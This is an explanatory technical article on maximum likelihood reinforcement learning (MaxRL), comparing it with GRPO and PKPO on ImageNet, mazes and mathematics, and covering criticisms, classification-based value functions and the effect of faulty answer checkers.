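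Computing $p$ directly is infeasible, but a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the slope of the truncated series. The program makes $N$ attempts at a question, and $K$ of them succeed. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up $S_i$, the slope of the log-probability of attempt $i$, over the successes and divides by $N$. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) divides the same sum by $K$ instead. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, its slope gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/100.

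To see why this works, note that the slope of $\ln p$ is the average of $S_i$ over successful attempts. When at least one attempt succeeds, dividing by $K$ gives an unbiased estimate of that average. When none does, the estimate is zero. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$, so the expected estimate is

$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\times\frac{\text{slope of }p}{p}$$

which is exactly the slope of the first $N$ terms. More attempts usually just reduce noise, but here they also bring the objective closer to likelihood. In practice, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the average slope of all the attempts to reduce noise and skip questions with no success, which removes one term from the series.

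### Experiments with MaxRL

Image classification allows a direct comparison with maximum likelihood, because cross-entropy training maximises the likelihood exactly. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on ImageNet, rewarding it only when a label drawn from its predictions was correct. With 1,000 labels, its first guesses were right about 0.1% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress, while MaxRL with 1,024 or more guesses per image came close to cross-entropy. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports a similar result with a different approximation to maximum likelihood. This test is especially hard for ordinary reinforcement learning because the network starts from random guesses, whereas language models usually begin with some ability.

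They also trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve mazes and a 360-million-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at least once. PKPO directly maximises the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

| | Mazes, 1 attempt | Mazes, 256 attempts | Mathematics, 1 attempt | Mathematics, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
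| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On mazes, MaxRL beat PKPO even at 16 attempts, the number PKPO was trained to optimize for (92.2% against 76.7%). In mathematics, MaxRL's advantage was small with one attempt and large with many. This is consistent with MaxRL giving more weight to questions the model rarely solves.

The largest test used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when the models had one attempt at each problem. When they had many, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same success rate. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the original 4-billion-parameter model and its GRPO version each solved 23, and the MaxRL version solved 27.

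### Criticism of the likelihood weights

The weight $1/p$ is largest for the hardest questions. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that the signal from these questions rests on very few successes, and that the questions still unsolved late in training are often faulty or too hard for the model. They compared ways of weighting questions on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. On programming problems, methods that focused on questions with success rates of 25% to 40% gave the best results over 100 attempts.

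Decugis and colleagues measured how fast the share of failures falls with more attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. If that share falls like $k^{-b}$ after $k$ attempts, a larger $b$ means a faster fall. The original model had a $b$ of 0.39. Training with a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation lowered it to 0.34, and MaxRL lowered it to 0.37. A weight of $1-p$ kept it at 0.39, although that weight is only about twice as large when $p$ is 1% as when it is 50%. Giving hard questions more weight helps, but these results do not show that the logarithm gives the best weights. In mathematics and programming, they got their best results by changing the weights during training.

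*SERA* (2026) objects that with a limited number of attempts, MaxRL's expected update is smaller than the likelihood's, by an amount that differs between questions. With 16 attempts, a question that the model solves 1% of the time gets 15% of the weight it would get under likelihood, while one that it solves half the time gets almost all of it. The average update over a batch can therefore point in a different direction from the likelihood gradient. *SERA* adjusts the number of attempts per question to reduce this effect.

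Fine-tuning only on correct answers can also work badly, despite its link to $\ln p$. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) generated answers once, kept the correct ones and trained on them by maximizing likelihood. The best of nine configurations did not improve on the original model, and GRPO was 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate. In a controlled experiment, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that training only on successes reinforced many invalid steps that happened to appear in correct answers. GRPO weakens steps that are more common in failures. MaxRL generates new answers throughout training, and it also learns from failures because it subtracts the average slope.

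### Predicting future rewards by classification

Many reinforcement learning systems also train a value function, which predicts the total future reward after an action. The usual loss is squared error. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divided the range of possible values into bins and used cross-entropy instead. The network gives each bin a probability, and its prediction is the mean of that distribution.

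Training then needs a target distribution instead of a single number. For a target value of 3.3 and bins centred on whole numbers, the "two-hot" method puts 70% of the probability on 3 and 30% on 4, so the mean is still 3.3. Another method, HL-Gauss, spreads the target with a Gaussian. With the recommended standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths, it puts about 13% on 2, 46% on 3, 34% on 4 and 5% on 5.

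HL-Gauss improved performance by about 30% on single Atari games with one type of large network, by 67% in robotic manipulation and by 40% in the word game Wordle. When one network learned many Atari games, its scores were 1.8 to 2.1 times as high as with squared error. Farebrother and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the training targets, which are noisy and keep changing because they usually include the network's own predictions of later rewards. That may be why cross-entropy has a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning than in Hui and Belkin's tests on ordinary tasks.

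These results are good evidence for log loss as a way to train a network, but weaker evidence for density estimation. The engineer chooses the Gaussian's width, so the probabilities do not describe how often each total reward occurs. C51, an older method that Farebrother and colleagues also tested, is designed to learn the distribution of total rewards.

If the only outcome is success or failure, the value is the probability of success. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses a network that predicts an agent's chance of eventual success, and gives credit to actions that are followed by a rise in this prediction. Training such a network with log loss on the final outcomes would be ordinary NLL training.

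### Exploration, graded rewards and false positives

None of these likelihoods determines which actions to try. If a model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts on average, a batch of 16 attempts contains no success 99.8% of the time, and MaxRL then learns nothing from that question. Giving successes more weight can't help until one occurs, so training still depends on a starting model that succeeds often enough or on a separate method of exploration.

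Graded rewards fit likelihood less naturally than success and failure do. Tajwar and colleagues maximised the logarithm of the expected reward in mazes where shorter paths earned more, and this beat GRPO. One can read a reward between 0 and 1 as the chance of passing an imaginary test, but a negative expected reward has no logarithm. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which model has the highest expected reward, but it does change the logarithmic objective, because it shrinks the ratios between rewards. A reward of 2 is twice a reward of 1, while 12 is only about 9% more than 11.

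Even for yes-or-no rewards, the logarithm may not match what the user wants. Raising the success rate on one question from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 to the expected number of correct answers and 0.18 to the log-likelihood. Raising it from 1% to 2% on another question adds 0.01 to the expected number of correct answers but 0.69 to the log-likelihood. Someone who earns a fixed amount per correct answer should prefer the first improvement.

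Maximizing the likelihood of success also assumes that success is defined correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers, and likelihood weights can make this worse. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the likelihood weight is 2. If it answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, 91% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the weight is 91.
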